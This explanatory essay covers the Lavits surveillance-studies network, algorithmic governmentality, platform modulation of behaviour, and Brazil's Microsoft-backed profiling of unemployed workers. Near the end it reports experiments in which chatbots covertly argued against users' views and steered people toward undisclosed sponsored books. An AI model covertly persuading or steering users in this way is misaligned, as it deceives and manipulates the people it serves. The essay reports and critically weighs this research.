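# Lavits research on algorithmic governance, data capitalism and tecnopolítica

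## What is Lavits, and what do its main concepts mean?

Lavits, the Latin American Network for Surveillance, Technology and Society Studies, brings together researchers, activists and artists who study how governments and companies watch people, gather data about them and use the data to steer their behaviour. It began in 2009, and Brazilians have done most of the organising. Much of its work on algorithms comes from Fernanda Bruno, of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, and her co-authors. They have written about automated decisions in Brazil's public employment service and about the "psychic economy of algorithms", Bruno's name for the investment in capturing and using psychological and emotional data. They take their vocabulary mostly from French philosophy and have reworked it for a region with a colonial past and recent memories of dictatorship.

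### The network

The founding event was a symposium in Curitiba, in southern Brazil, on 4–6 March 2009. In *Apresentação*, their introduction to the proceedings, the organisers Firmino, Bruno and Kanashiro (2009) wrote that they knew of no earlier Latin American meeting with the same focus. Surveillance studies had been developing in the northern hemisphere since the 1990s, and the organisers thought its central idea, the "surveillance society", was a Euro-American one that few people had tried out elsewhere. Surveillance in Latin America had a different history. The security services had kept habits from authoritarian regimes, and the region was also monitored from abroad, above all by the United States, through the "war on drugs" and migration control.

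The organisers also admitted that Brazilians, and papers about Brazil, had dominated the meeting. Thirteen years later, the network's "Latin American" scope was still partly an aspiration. In *Building a Latin American Agenda for Studies on Surveillance, Technology, and Society*, a 2022 article that sets out the network's programme, Firmino and Bruno write that Brazilians largely organise it, with contributions from Argentina, Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. They count integration between countries, on little money, among its main challenges.

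Further symposia followed in Toluca (2010), Rio de Janeiro (2015), Buenos Aires (2016), Santiago (2017) and Salvador (2019). The Toluca meeting led to a joint project on data processing funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre, according to Lavits's call for papers for Santiago. The Ford Foundation has supported the network since 2015, funding two research and action projects, one on asymmetries of surveillance and a later one on extractivism and "decolonial agendas" after the Covid-19 pandemic. The Surveillance Studies Network, an international scholarly body, co-funded the Salvador symposium, its first regional event. Lavits also helped to organise inteLA, a forum on the democratic oversight of intelligence agencies planned for March 2026 in Brazil. In July 2026 Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br (2026), approved R$100,000 for a Lavits symposium scheduled for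 26–28 August in Rio de Janeiro.

Lavits combines research and campaigning in most of its work. One project documented how police used helicopters as shooting platforms over Rio's favelas. Firmino and Bruno credit the project's report, together with other civil actions, with influencing the Supreme Court's decision to prohibit police operations there during the pandemic, though this is the network's own assessment. The network also campaigns for a legal ban on facial recognition.

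### From Foucault to algorithmic governmentality

The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault used the word "government" in an old, wide sense to mean any way of directing how people conduct themselves, whether by a king, a doctor or a parent. In lectures of the late 1970s he compared several ways of doing it. Law forbids certain acts, while discipline prescribes how to behave and trains people until they comply. What he called security instead lets people and goods circulate, and works on their surroundings so that unwanted events become rarer or less harmful. For example, a town that wants slower traffic outside a school can fine speeding drivers, drill learners in careful driving, or find out where accidents happen and narrow the road there, so that most drivers slow down without being ordered to.

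Gilles Deleuze, a philosopher and friend of Foucault's, thought computers had pushed this further. In a short 1990 essay on "societies of control", he argued that control in the open was gradually replacing closed institutions such as the school, the factory and the prison. This control works by modulation, which means steering people's behaviour by continuously adjusting the environment in which they act. Deleuze used an example from his collaborator Félix Guattari, who had imagined a city where people open the doors of their building and district with an electronic card that may fail on a certain day or between certain hours. Many office workers now carry a similar card. The reader on the door uses only a few data points, such as the card number, the clearance and the time. Deleuze called someone treated in this way a *dividual*, a bundle of separate traits rather than an individual, who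 by definition cannot be divided.

Antoinette Rouvroy, a Belgian legal philosopher at the University of Namur, and Thomas Berns, a philosopher in Brussels, built on both thinkers. *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (Rouvroy and Berns, 2013) defines algorithmic governmentality as a kind of rationality that rests on the automated collection, aggregation and analysis of massive amounts of data to model, anticipate and affect possible behaviour in advance. Rouvroy and Berns divide it into three stages, which run together in practice.

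The first step is collecting data. States gather it for security, companies for marketing, and scientists for research, and individuals post a lot themselves. Most of this data consists of traces people leave without quite handing them over, such as a purchase, a journey or the use of a word. It is stored by default, and nobody has to know in advance what it will be used for, so consent loses most of its meaning. People do not mind leaving these traces because each one is trivial, and the traces seem sure to be true because nobody intended them as statements.

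In the next stage, data mining, software searches the collected data for correlations with little human intervention and no hypothesis to test. Older statistics started from a hypothesis and agreed categories and measured individuals against an average, whereas data mining relates each case only to other measurements, which keep changing. Rouvroy and Berns do not object to correlations themselves, but they worry that people stop doubting them, forget that a correlation is not a cause, and overlook *performative* effects, in which a prediction helps to bring about what it predicts. For example, a bank that charges a higher rate to customers it has classed as likely defaulters may push some of them into default.

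In the last stage, the correlations become profiles, which are applied to people to predict what they will do. A profile may be used to decide on a loan, an insurance premium or the next product shown on the screen, and it can affect people without any command. Rouvroy and Berns expect such action to target people's surroundings more and more, making disobedience unlikely rather than forbidden. This is what Foucault called security, with the addition of sensors.

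In their example, a traveller looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa leaving in three days and sees a price of €180. She searches elsewhere, finds nothing better, and comes back half an hour later to a price of €230. The website has profiled her as a "captive traveller", who needs the ticket and will pay. If she changes computer and internet address, the price is €180 again, but the seller counts on her buying in alarm before she thinks of trying this. The example is a very clear illustration but weak evidence, because it doesn't name the airline or include a repeated test, and fares also change for other reasons, such as the number of seats left. Showing that a profile caused the rise would take many simultaneous searches from different machines.

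The larger claim is that algorithmic governmentality uses fragments of data smaller than an individual to build profiles broader than any one individual, without ever asking the person to explain herself. Failures do not interrupt this process either. When the aim is to catch every fraudster or terrorist, wrongly flagging a passenger does not count as an error, and a missed case becomes new data for refining the model.

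Rouvroy and Berns argue that power reaches people through profiles more than through their understanding or will. They say outright that people are not reducible to their data or wholly controlled by their devices, and they grant that designers' intentions and customers' demands shape the systems. Their thesis doesn't specify how often this steering works, so a reader could accept it and still think the effects are small.

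Government *by* algorithms also differs from the governance *of* algorithms, which means the rules that people impose on such systems. A delivery app that changes a courier's pay from hour to hour is an example of the first, and a law requiring the company to explain the changes would be an example of the second. Rouvroy and Berns discuss the European data protection directive of 1995, which protected people against significant decisions based solely on automated processing. They point out that this protection covered only data about identifiable persons, while profiling can also work on anonymous data. Rules written for the individual may therefore miss a form of power that operates on dividuals.

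### Three names for the economy behind it

Scholars have several names for the economy that funds profiling on this scale. Shoshana Zuboff, an American scholar of business, uses "surveillance capitalism" for a form of accumulation, pioneered by Google, in which companies record what people do, use the records to predict what they will do next, and profit from the predictions and from influencing what they do. "Platform capitalism", associated with the digital economy theorist Nick Srnicek, focuses on companies that place themselves between groups of users, take a share of their dealings and record them all. "Data capitalism", the broadest of the three terms, means an economy that extracts value from digital data and gives more power to those able to collect and interpret them, whatever their business model.

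A food delivery app fits all three terms. Zuboff's "surveillance capitalism" describes the app's forecast of when a customer will be hungry, Srnicek's "platform capitalism" describes its position between restaurant, courier and customer, and "data capitalism" describes the fact that only the company sees all the data. In the agenda article, Firmino and Bruno use the first two terms but not "data capitalism". They use "surveillance capitalism" when discussing data extraction and the big technology companies' growing role in public administration, and "platform capitalism" when discussing delivery work during the pandemic. Couriers produced data about themselves and their customers, but they also took on the risk of infection for people who could afford to stay at home. The choice of term matters here because an account that looked only at prediction would miss that transfer of risk.

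### *Tecnopolíticas da vigilância*

The network's ideas came together in a 2018 book, *Tecnopolíticas da vigilância: Perspectivas da margem* ("Technopolitics of surveillance: perspectives from the margin"), which Bruno edited with Bruno Cardoso, Marta Kanashiro, Luciana Guilhon and Lucas Melgaço. *A vigilância como objeto de pesquisa* (Saliba, 2021), a review of the book, notes that it treats technopolitics as disputed territory rather than dystopia. *Tecnopolítica* in this sense means that people exercise power through technologies and can also contest it through them.

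The book has four parts. One, "Governability and neoliberalism", opens with Zuboff on Alphabet, Google's parent company. Firmino then writes on security and territory in the neoliberal city, and Cardoso on the security technology Brazil adopted around the 2014 World Cup and 2016 Olympics. The part ends with a translation of Rouvroy and Berns's article on government by algorithms and a chapter by Danilo Doneda and Virgílio Almeida on why opaque algorithms need regulation.

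"Culture of surveillance" is about people's own part in watching and being watched. The sociologist David Lyon writes about sharing and exposure online, and Pablo Rodríguez about the "spectacle of the dividual" in social networks. "(In)Visibilities" contains Bruno's chapter on Rio, the best short example of what *tecnopolítica* means. The city's Operations Centre uses large amounts of urban data to spot irregularities and sometimes intervene before they occur, and Bruno warns about the performative use of such predictions. But drones can also serve residents. In Vila Autódromo, a community facing removal because of the Olympic works, a mapping project photographed the area with a drone and gave the pictures to the residents.

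The last part, "Technoresistances", is about whether people can resist control with the same technologies that make it possible. Henrique Parra studies activists who treat privacy as a common good that has to be defended collectively. Rafael Evangelista and three co-authors write about the collective mapping of surveillance cameras and about mobile games that extract personal data.

Saliba calls all the book's contributors members of Lavits, which cannot be right. Rouvroy and Berns had published their article in a French journal five years earlier, and Zuboff also developed her work on surveillance capitalism independently of the network. Lyon, of Queen's University in Canada, has closer ties because he was an invited speaker at Curitiba, but he came as a leading figure of the northern field. Bruno and Firmino helped to found the network. The label also suits Cardoso, one of the book's editors,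 and Rodríguez, who works in Buenos Aires. Parra and Evangelista come from Pimentalab in São Paulo and Labjor in Campinas, two laboratories that Firmino and Bruno list as part of the network's history. The book's general theory of algorithmic power therefore comes mostly from outside the network, whose own contribution lies more in the cases and in how they change the theory.

### Data extractivism and the decolonial agenda

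One such challenge to the theory concerns race. Rouvroy and Berns describe profiling that appears to treat everyone equally, "the Sikh and the Icelander" alike, because it doesn't use familiar social categories, but they stress that this equality is only apparent. Firmino and Bruno start from Brazil, where that appearance is hard to sustain because Black people already bear the brunt of police stops and imprisonment. They call facial recognition racist and discriminatory. They conclude that there are many surveillance societies rather than a single one, and that research has to begin with local histories.

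Lavits researchers put colonial history first. They describe colonialism as "recursive" because it returns in new technical forms. Latin America, which once supplied metals and slave labour, now supplies data and serves as a testbed for technologies that arrive without adequate legal or social protection. The researchers use *extractivist* to describe technologies and practices that large corporations and states develop to extract data, value and knowledge about individuals, territories and populations. This includes information about behaviour, emotion, biometrics, health and labour. University email is an everyday example. A project by the network examined 335 public institutions of higher education in South America and found that around 80% had agreements with big technology companies, chiefly Google and Microsoft.

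That figure shows dependence on foreign suppliers, but not what the companies do with the data. It is not by itself evidence of colonialism, since universities in rich countries buy the same services. The analogy with mining is also imperfect, because copying a record does not remove the original the way mining removes ore. The analogy is stronger on the question of who gains and who has a say in the terms. Firmino and Bruno add that the comparison is partly literal, because the machinery of data extraction consumes natural resources and harms the environment.

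Their *decolonial agenda* is a programme of research, teaching and activism that responds to this diagnosis. Firmino and Bruno want to study appropriation as well as expropriation, and they do not ask Latin Americans to give up digital technology. They borrow the philosopher Yuk Hui's idea of *technodiversity*, the view that technology has no universal form and different peoples can develop their own. They look for this diversity among indigenous peoples, feminist collectives and activists in the urban peripheries. They also doubt that the liberal idea of an individual with rights is sufficient, and point to newer legal notions such as diffuse ownership and the rights of nature. Some activists from a project on digital activism in Rio's largest favelas went on to begin master's and doctoral research at a Lavits laboratory, with funding from the network.

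## How do platforms shape what people do, according to Fernanda Bruno and her co-authors?

Bruno developed her account of platforms most fully with Anna Bentes and Paulo Faltay in *Economia psíquica dos algoritmos e laboratório de plataforma* (2019). They argue that platforms steer people mainly by changing what appears on the screen and what is easy to do next. This is modulation in Deleuze's sense, and in their view it can work even when a company has no accurate picture of anyone's personality. The article draws on published cases and other people's research and reports no experiment of its own, so evidence of how strongly platforms influence people has to come from elsewhere.

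### The psychic economy of algorithms

Companies have long collected clicks, likes and shares. Bruno and her co-authors think companies now also want to know the emotional tone of these actions, and design their products to capture it. Facebook added its Like button in 2009. In 2013 it let people attach a feeling to a post by choosing from more than 200 faces for states such as hopeful, exhausted or nostalgic, and in 2016 it offered six reactions to other people's posts. When someone picks the "exhausted" face, software can record and count that mood more easily than if they had written "what a day".

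The article opens with a document that leaked from Facebook's Australian office in 2017. Two executives had prepared it for a large bank, and it described how the company monitored young people's posts and photos in real time to work out when they felt anxious, defeated or nervous. It covered 1.9 million school pupils, 1.5 million university students and three million young workers. Because the document was a sales pitch, it is better evidence of what Facebook thought advertisers would pay for than of the company's actual ability to detect moods.

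Bruno and her colleagues divide the psychic economy into three layers. The first is the business model, in which platforms sell advertisers access to narrowly defined groups and the chance to reach people in the middle of an activity. The second is knowledge, meaning the patterns that machine learning finds in the data and the psychological theories companies use to interpret them. The third is the management of conduct, in which companies use this knowledge to arrange the choices on the screen.

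Each layer reinforces the others. Suppose a music app's records show that a listener skips fast songs after eleven at night. The company plays her slower ones, and she listens for another half hour. The company can then sell more advertising time and use the new records to improve its next selection.

The theories in the knowledge layer come largely from behavioural economics, which treats people as "predictably irrational", a phrase the economist Dan Ariely made popular. If people make the same mistakes in the same situations, a designer can influence their behaviour by arranging the situation. Bruno and her co-authors also quote a 2012 study in which Yoram Bachrach, Michal Kosinski and colleagues predicted personality from Facebook activity. Extraversion was the easiest trait to predict and agreeableness the hardest. The researchers suggested using such predictions to tailor advertisements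 and recommendations, which linked their research to commerce and the steering of behaviour.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained its data through *thisisyourdigitallife*, a personality test that ran as a Facebook app. The test used the "Big Five" model, which scores people on extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. About 270,000 people took it. Without their knowledge, the app also gave access to their Facebook friends' data, for a total of about 87 million profiles. In March 2018, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* reported that the company had used this data to target political advertising for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

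Bruno and her co-authors use the case to show that profiling works on a double scale. On one scale, the software compares fragments of many people, which Deleuze calls "dividuals". It might find that test-takers who score high on extraversion also tend to have more friends and post more often. On the other scale, it uses such patterns to target individuals. It can class a woman who never took the test as a probable extravert because she has 900 friends and posts every day, without anyone studying her as a whole person. A campaign can then send her a different advertisement from the one her neighbour sees. The test mattered less for what it revealed about the people who took it than as a "Trojan horse" for reaching data about relationships.

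This explains how the targeting was supposed to work, but there is much less evidence that it changed votes. Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, boasted of its methods in a 2016 talk about Ted Cruz's presidential campaign, but he was selling them, and Cruz lost the nomination. Bruno and her colleagues write that promises to predict personality and guide behaviour are far from consistently reliable. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of persuasive AI and found that all of them changed people's attitudes, but that tailoring messages to the individual had little more effect than sending everyone the same one. They did not test Cambridge Analytica's advertisements, but their result counts against the company's assumption that knowing more about a voter makes a message much more persuasive.

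In *WhatsApp and political instability in Brazil*, Evangelista and Bruno (2019) examine how misinformation spread during the 2018 presidential campaign, which Jair Bolsonaro won with few of a candidate's traditional resources. One hypothesis they discuss is that his campaign succeeded by using internet platforms to reach voters directly. They argue that once campaigns take over WhatsApp, its design gives users no way to notice that someone is monitoring and managing them. Here organisers and forwarded messages steer users more than a ranked feed does, so the case broadens the theory. But the hypothesis about Bolsonaro's victory remains unconfirmed, because tracing how messages spread cannot establish how many votes they changed.

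### From prediction to capture

Early recommendation systems tried to predict how a user would rate a film or a song, and their makers judged them by how accurate the predictions were. The anthropologist Nick Seaver has described how the industry moved from this predictive model to one of capture, in which a good system holds people's attention. Bruno and her colleagues build on Seaver's work. The capture model gives less weight to stars, likes and written comments, and more to watching time, pauses and skipped songs.

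The two models can lead to opposite recommendations. A viewer might give a documentary five stars but abandon it after ten minutes, then watch three hours of a baking contest that she would give two stars. A system that relies on ratings will recommend another documentary, whereas a system built for capture will recommend more baking shows, because the companies that use it trust what people do over what they say they like.

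Seaver calls the change a "captological turn", after the "captology" of B.J. Fogg, who founded a laboratory at Stanford University to study computers as persuasive technologies. Designers in this tradition try to make using a product a habit, so that people come back with little conscious thought. Bruno (2022) gives two examples of their "nudges" in *Racionalidade algorítmica & subjetividade maquínica*. Netflix loads the next episode automatically, because people are more likely to let something run on than to start something new. Uber offers drivers their next ride before the current one ends, which makes them less likely to take a break. Bruno finds it paradoxical that companies design for people whose rationality is limited, yet address them as free entrepreneurs responsible for all their choices.

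The 2019 article goes too far when it suggests that acting on people in real time makes prediction unnecessary. To choose which episode or post comes next, a company still has to estimate what will keep the user there. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, describe feeds as rankings of items by the views, clicks and watching time they are likely to generate, which means platforms predict attention instead of approval. Bruno's 2022 chapter comes closer to recognizing this role for prediction. It cites Facebook's claim that its AI platform could make six million predictions per second, and ties such predictions to what she calls the hijacking of the future.

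People stay on a platform both because its design exploits their weaknesses and because they enjoy what they find there, and the time they spend watching doesn't show how much each reason contributes.

### The platform laboratory

A company can experiment on its users continuously by changing the screen for some and not for others. Bruno and her co-authors call this a platform laboratory. Users know little about these tests, even though the company observes almost everything they do. Bruno's 2022 chapter cites Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who wrote in 2014 that Google ran about 10,000 experiments a year on search and advertising. About 1,000 were running at any time, and each visitor took part in dozens. Varian thought such tests were a cheaper and more reliable guide to decisions than the opinions of highly paid staff.

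The number of these tests is weak evidence of power over people, since many concern page layout or the order of search results. But a randomised test is the best way to find out whether a design change causes people to behave differently. Because Google can run thousands of them and outsiders can run very few, platforms probably hold much of the best evidence on modulation. This makes it hard for researchers to confirm or refute Bruno's thesis.

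Bruno sees this culture of testing as an old dream of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Engineers try their models directly on the world instead of first testing a theory under controlled conditions. She calls the laboratory performative because it mainly produces effects on people and only secondarily describes them. For example, if a red button attracts more clicks than a blue one, a company can turn every button red without knowing why.

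### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

One of these experiments became public when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* in the journal *PNAS*. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University. They wanted to know whether people's emotions spread through a social network without face-to-face contact.

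The experiment ran for a week in January 2012 and involved 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. Facebook hid some of the friends' positive posts from one group's News Feeds and some of the negative ones from another's. Each of these posts had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number, but stayed visible on the friend's own page. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

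| Posts that Facebook hid | Change in positive words | Change in negative words | Total words written, relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points | 96.7% |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points | 99.7% |

The experiment included so many people that chance is unlikely to explain these differences, but they are tiny. The largest was about 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another). Word counts are also an indirect measure of feeling, because someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful remark without being any less cheerful.

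Bruno and her colleagues accept that the emotional effects were negligible and focus on the last column of the table. They report that exposure to emotional content, whether positive or negative, made users more active and engaged, and they take this as a clue to why companies moved from prediction to capture. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because Facebook only removed emotional posts and never added any. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% less, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote only 0.3% less. The experiment did not test whether seeing more emotion than usual would make people write more. The researchers also did not report time on the site, and a person who writes less may still scroll for longer.

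The paper does, though, support Bruno's case about Facebook's motives more than her article suggests. She and her co-authors mention the finding about activity without much detail, as a kind of side effect. But Kramer and his colleagues introduce the whole experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, one of many tests that Facebook ran on its ranking algorithm.

The users had not agreed to this particular experiment, but the researchers treated Facebook's general data policy as consent. Cornell's ethics board decided that the study fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. In July 2014 Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, published an expression of concern. He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, but that it might not have fully respected the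 principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. The case supports Bruno's complaint that many platform experiments follow no common protocol.

### Do small effects and wrong predictions matter?

Kramer and his colleagues argued that their small effects mattered because of Facebook's size. They calculated that even the weakest effect would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. Bruno, Bentes and Faltay repeat this argument and add that errors do not mean there are no effects.

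The arithmetic is right, but the total can mislead. If 100 million people write 100 words each, one fewer positive word per 1,000 adds up to 10 million fewer positive words. Yet the average person writes only a tenth of a positive word less, as if one person in ten dropped a single word and the rest changed nothing.

Whether the total matters depends on what is being added up. Votes add up to a result, so in an election with 100 million voters, shifting one in 1,000 would move 100,000 votes and could decide a close race. Advertising clicks add up to revenue in the same way. It is much less clear that missing cheerful words add up to anything, unless they reflect a real and lasting change in mood. The scale argument therefore gives a company a good reason to pursue tiny effects, but it doesn't show that the people affected have lost much control over their lives.

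If a platform wrongly classes a man as anxious and shows him advertisements for sleeping pills, the mistake affects what he sees, and his failure to click becomes data for the next attempt. Bruno and her colleagues are right that platforms can tolerate many such failures, but a mistake can affect someone without steering him. If errors push people in random directions, their effects may largely cancel out, and the advertiser has paid for nothing. Bruno and her colleagues also say that even a low success rate is high compared with traditional targeted advertising, but they give no figures.

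### What later experiments found

Since 2019, researchers outside the companies have found ways to alter feeds themselves. Stray and colleagues recruited 9,386 people in the United States who installed a browser extension that rearranged their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. The five new rankings promoted material such as constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news. On average, they reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points. People spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X, but each change was under half a minute a day.

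This experiment tested a benign form of modulation and found a weak effect. The researchers could not reach people's phones, and they expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. That is plausible because, as *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) explains, such experiments break the usual assumption that one person's outcome does not depend on what others receive. A participant with a calmer feed still talks to friends whose feeds have not changed, and writers still have the same reasons to post angry things.

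Earlier experiments with Meta, Facebook's parent company, had found no effect on political attitudes when researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved from a chronological to an algorithmic feed became more engaged with the platform and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration. Switching the algorithm off had little effect. According to the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

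This experiment supports Bruno's theory more than the other feed experiments do. A change in people's surroundings altered what they did, and their own actions then preserved the change. The result also implies that studies that only switch an algorithm off can miss the influence it has already had. But people's party allegiance did not change, and the experiment could not show whether X intended the political shift or whether it was a by-product of ranking posts for engagement.

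Chatbots allow a more direct test of hidden influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom were given a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. This counts against the view that influence is strongest when people don't notice it. But the covert chatbot argued only when the subject came up, so users may have seen few of its arguments, and the experiment measured opinion on one policy, not purchases or time spent.

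Other studies confirm that open persuasion can be powerful. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, and got people to give more real money to charity. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports earlier experiments with almost 77,000 people, found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In all these studies, however, the researchers assigned people to the conversation. Outside a study, a user can close the window or never raise the subject. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reviews the evidence and so far finds no sign that AI persuades people as strongly in everyday life as it does in experiments.

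Hidden steering works much better when it aims to change a choice instead of an opinion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to pick an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, without telling the participants. When the chatbots tried to persuade, they nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. This is closer to what Bruno and her co-authors describe, since the platform controls the options and only has to influence the next step. But people are also easy to steer in this case, because choosing an unfamiliar book carries little risk and few people arrive with a firm preference. The experiment measured only one choice, so it doesn't show whether such steering would work as well on someone who uses the same chatbot every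 day and learns to distrust its recommendations.

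## What happens when governments act on predictions about people?

When an authority acts on a prediction about someone, it changes that person's situation before they have done anything. Bruno calls this the hijacking of the future (*sequestro do futuro*). She sees the future as a range of open possibilities, some of them unexpected, which narrows when somebody uses a prediction to decide what a person may see or try. She applies the phrase to social media feeds too. But a government can also search people or withhold services from them, and people can rarely switch to a competitor.

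### Acting on what has not happened yet

In predictive policing, software estimates where crimes are likely to happen or who is likely to commit them, and the police act on the estimates. Bruno sees a risk that people will be condemned in advance. A man accused of a burglary can produce an alibi, but if the police stop him because a model rates him a likely burglar, he has no event to dispute. He has less room to negotiate, defend himself or contest the decision.

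Such predictions can also be performative. Suppose the police send extra patrols to a district that a model ranks as high-risk. The officers see more drug dealing there and record it, and the new records raise the district's ranking, even if dealing is just as common in other districts. The prediction is also hard to prove wrong, because when officers stop a man and no burglary follows, they can say they prevented one. Bruno warns of this effect but does not measure it in any police force, so we cannot tell from her argument how strong it is in practice.

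Acting early can also give people more options. Bruno's chapter on Rio de Janeiro's Operations Centre, which Saliba summarises, covers the city government's use of algorithms to manage traffic and floods. A flood forecast does not change the rain, but residents who hear it in time can leave and move their cars. A traffic forecast is partly performative, because drivers who avoid a road where the centre expects a jam may keep it clear and block another. Bruno is more concerned that the centre watches the city on a scale no resident can match. The danger grows when the prediction is about a person instead of the weather, and when that person cannot contest it.

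### Brazil's National Employment System

The network's most detailed study of such predictions is about unemployed people. *The National Employment System and automated management of unemployment* (Bruno, Cardoso and Faltay, 2021) examines a plan to use AI in Brazil's public employment service, SINE. The researchers worked with Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation, from August to December 2020. They read official documents, filed access-to-information requests, went through the job portal as a user would, and interviewed 11 people who knew the project or the issues around it. They could not find out how the model was trained.

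SINE, founded in 1975, refers workers to employers, guides them towards training and handles unemployment insurance. It held about 65 million worker records and served about 15 million workers a year through 1,600 centres and a website. Yet it accounted for only 3.53% of the workers who entered formal jobs in 2018. Its most common vacancies in 2019 were for production-line operators, janitors and shop salespeople.

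Jair Bolsonaro's government began to restructure the service in 2019. One part of the plan opened the database to private recruitment companies, and the government had approved 16 by November 2020. The workers' representatives on the council that oversees SINE's funding abstained or voted against this. One said in an interview that he worried about privacy and that such companies usually serve better-educated people than those who rely on SINE.

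The other part was an agreement with Microsoft, which the government published on 12 November 2020. It was to last 27 months, and neither side would pay the other. Microsoft would supply the software and the Ministry of Economy would supply data, staff and facilities. The ministry took sole responsibility for any decision based on Microsoft's recommendations, and Microsoft guaranteed no results.

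The first of the software's two main functions was to match workers to vacancies. The existing portal compared the occupational code on a worker's CV with the code on the vacancy. The new one would estimate how well a worker fitted each job from her work experience, earlier referrals (successful or not), the vacancies she had viewed and her use of the website. A former shop assistant might see a call-centre job, even though the codes differ, because employers had hired people with similar records. No one at SINE would review the matches.

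The second function was to profile up to 25 million workers and rank them by their risk of long-term unemployment, using much the same data along with characteristics of the place where each worker lived. Officials wanted local staff to give more individual help to the workers at highest risk, and planned to use the profiles in training policy.

### The test behind the agreement

In the second half of 2019, Microsoft and a Brazilian consultancy, EloGroup, had tested the idea on old records for one occupation, salesperson, in the metropolitan regions of Belo Horizonte and Curitiba and in two other cities. Microsoft reported that the algorithm was more than 70% effective, by which it meant that the algorithm would have recommended the most suitable vacancy to seven of every ten workers who had found a job in the past. The agreement's work plan cited this as proof that AI could raise SINE's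 potential for placing workers from a far lower rate to 70%.

Bruno and colleagues object that the test led to no hires, so nobody can compare it with SINE's actual results. Another weakness is that the figure, as Microsoft describes it, covers only people who found work. It doesn't count the unsuitable jobs the algorithm would also have recommended, so a program that recommended every vacancy to everyone would score 100%.

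The cases of the other three workers in every ten are more troubling. They had got the job, but the model rated their chances lower. Microsoft said the algorithm recommended only workers with more than a 60% probability of a match, so these three would presumably have missed out on a job they were able to get. This is the study's most concrete example of what Bruno means by hijacking the future. Officials also told the researchers that the profiling results "were not as good", but gave no figures.

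### The government's case

The government had good reasons to want a better service. Unemployment reached 14.6% in the third quarter of 2020, or about 14.1 million people, and SINE cost roughly R$150 million a year. In 2019 a government team consulted 80 people in Brasília, including 41 workers, and listed 23 problems. Workers could see a vacancy only if the occupational codes matched, even when the job required no experience. Employers had trouble finding candidates with disabilities, and many applicants missed their interviews. The employment secretariat said it lacked the expertise and equipment to do the work itself, and Microsoft was offering to do it for free. Officials also pointed to Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and the United States, where they believed profiling had saved money and made services more effective.

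Bruno and her co-authors doubt that Brazil can borrow much from countries with such different labour markets. But they accept that the new matching could give some workers a wider choice of jobs, and that finding the people who need most help is a worthwhile aim. The old portal also narrowed people's opportunities, and did so crudely, so the new system should be compared with it. The old portal had the advantage that workers could understand it, because they chose an occupation and saw the vacancies listed under it.

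As officials also stressed, workers could ignore the recommendations, and employers would still decide whom to hire. But under the plan, workers could not apply for jobs that the system had classified as unsuitable for them, because they would never see those vacancies. Employers could still invite workers who had shown no interest in a job.

### How a fair hiring rate can produce an unfair record

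The first of the study's three risks is that the system would reduce opportunities for the people who already struggle most. A model trained on past hires tends to favour workers who resemble them. Among SINE's users, young people, women and Black people have the most difficulty finding work, and they often have little schooling or experience.

This can happen even if employers treat everyone alike. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 workers are equally likely to be hired for a vacancy they are offered, but one group receives far fewer offers.

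| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offers received | 1,000 | 400 |
| Hires per offer | 10% | 10% |
| Total hires | 100 | 40 |
| Hires per worker | 10% | 4% |

A model trained only on who got a job will rate people in Group A as two and a half times as employable. If the service then shares out the next 1,400 offers in proportion to past hires, Group A again gets 1,000 and Group B gets 400, and the gap continues indefinitely. The result would be worse if the service used a cut-off and sent offers only to groups in which more than 5% of workers had found jobs. Group B would get none, and so would have no way to improve its record. The model's forecast that fewer people in Group B will find work would then be accurate because the service had sent them no offers.

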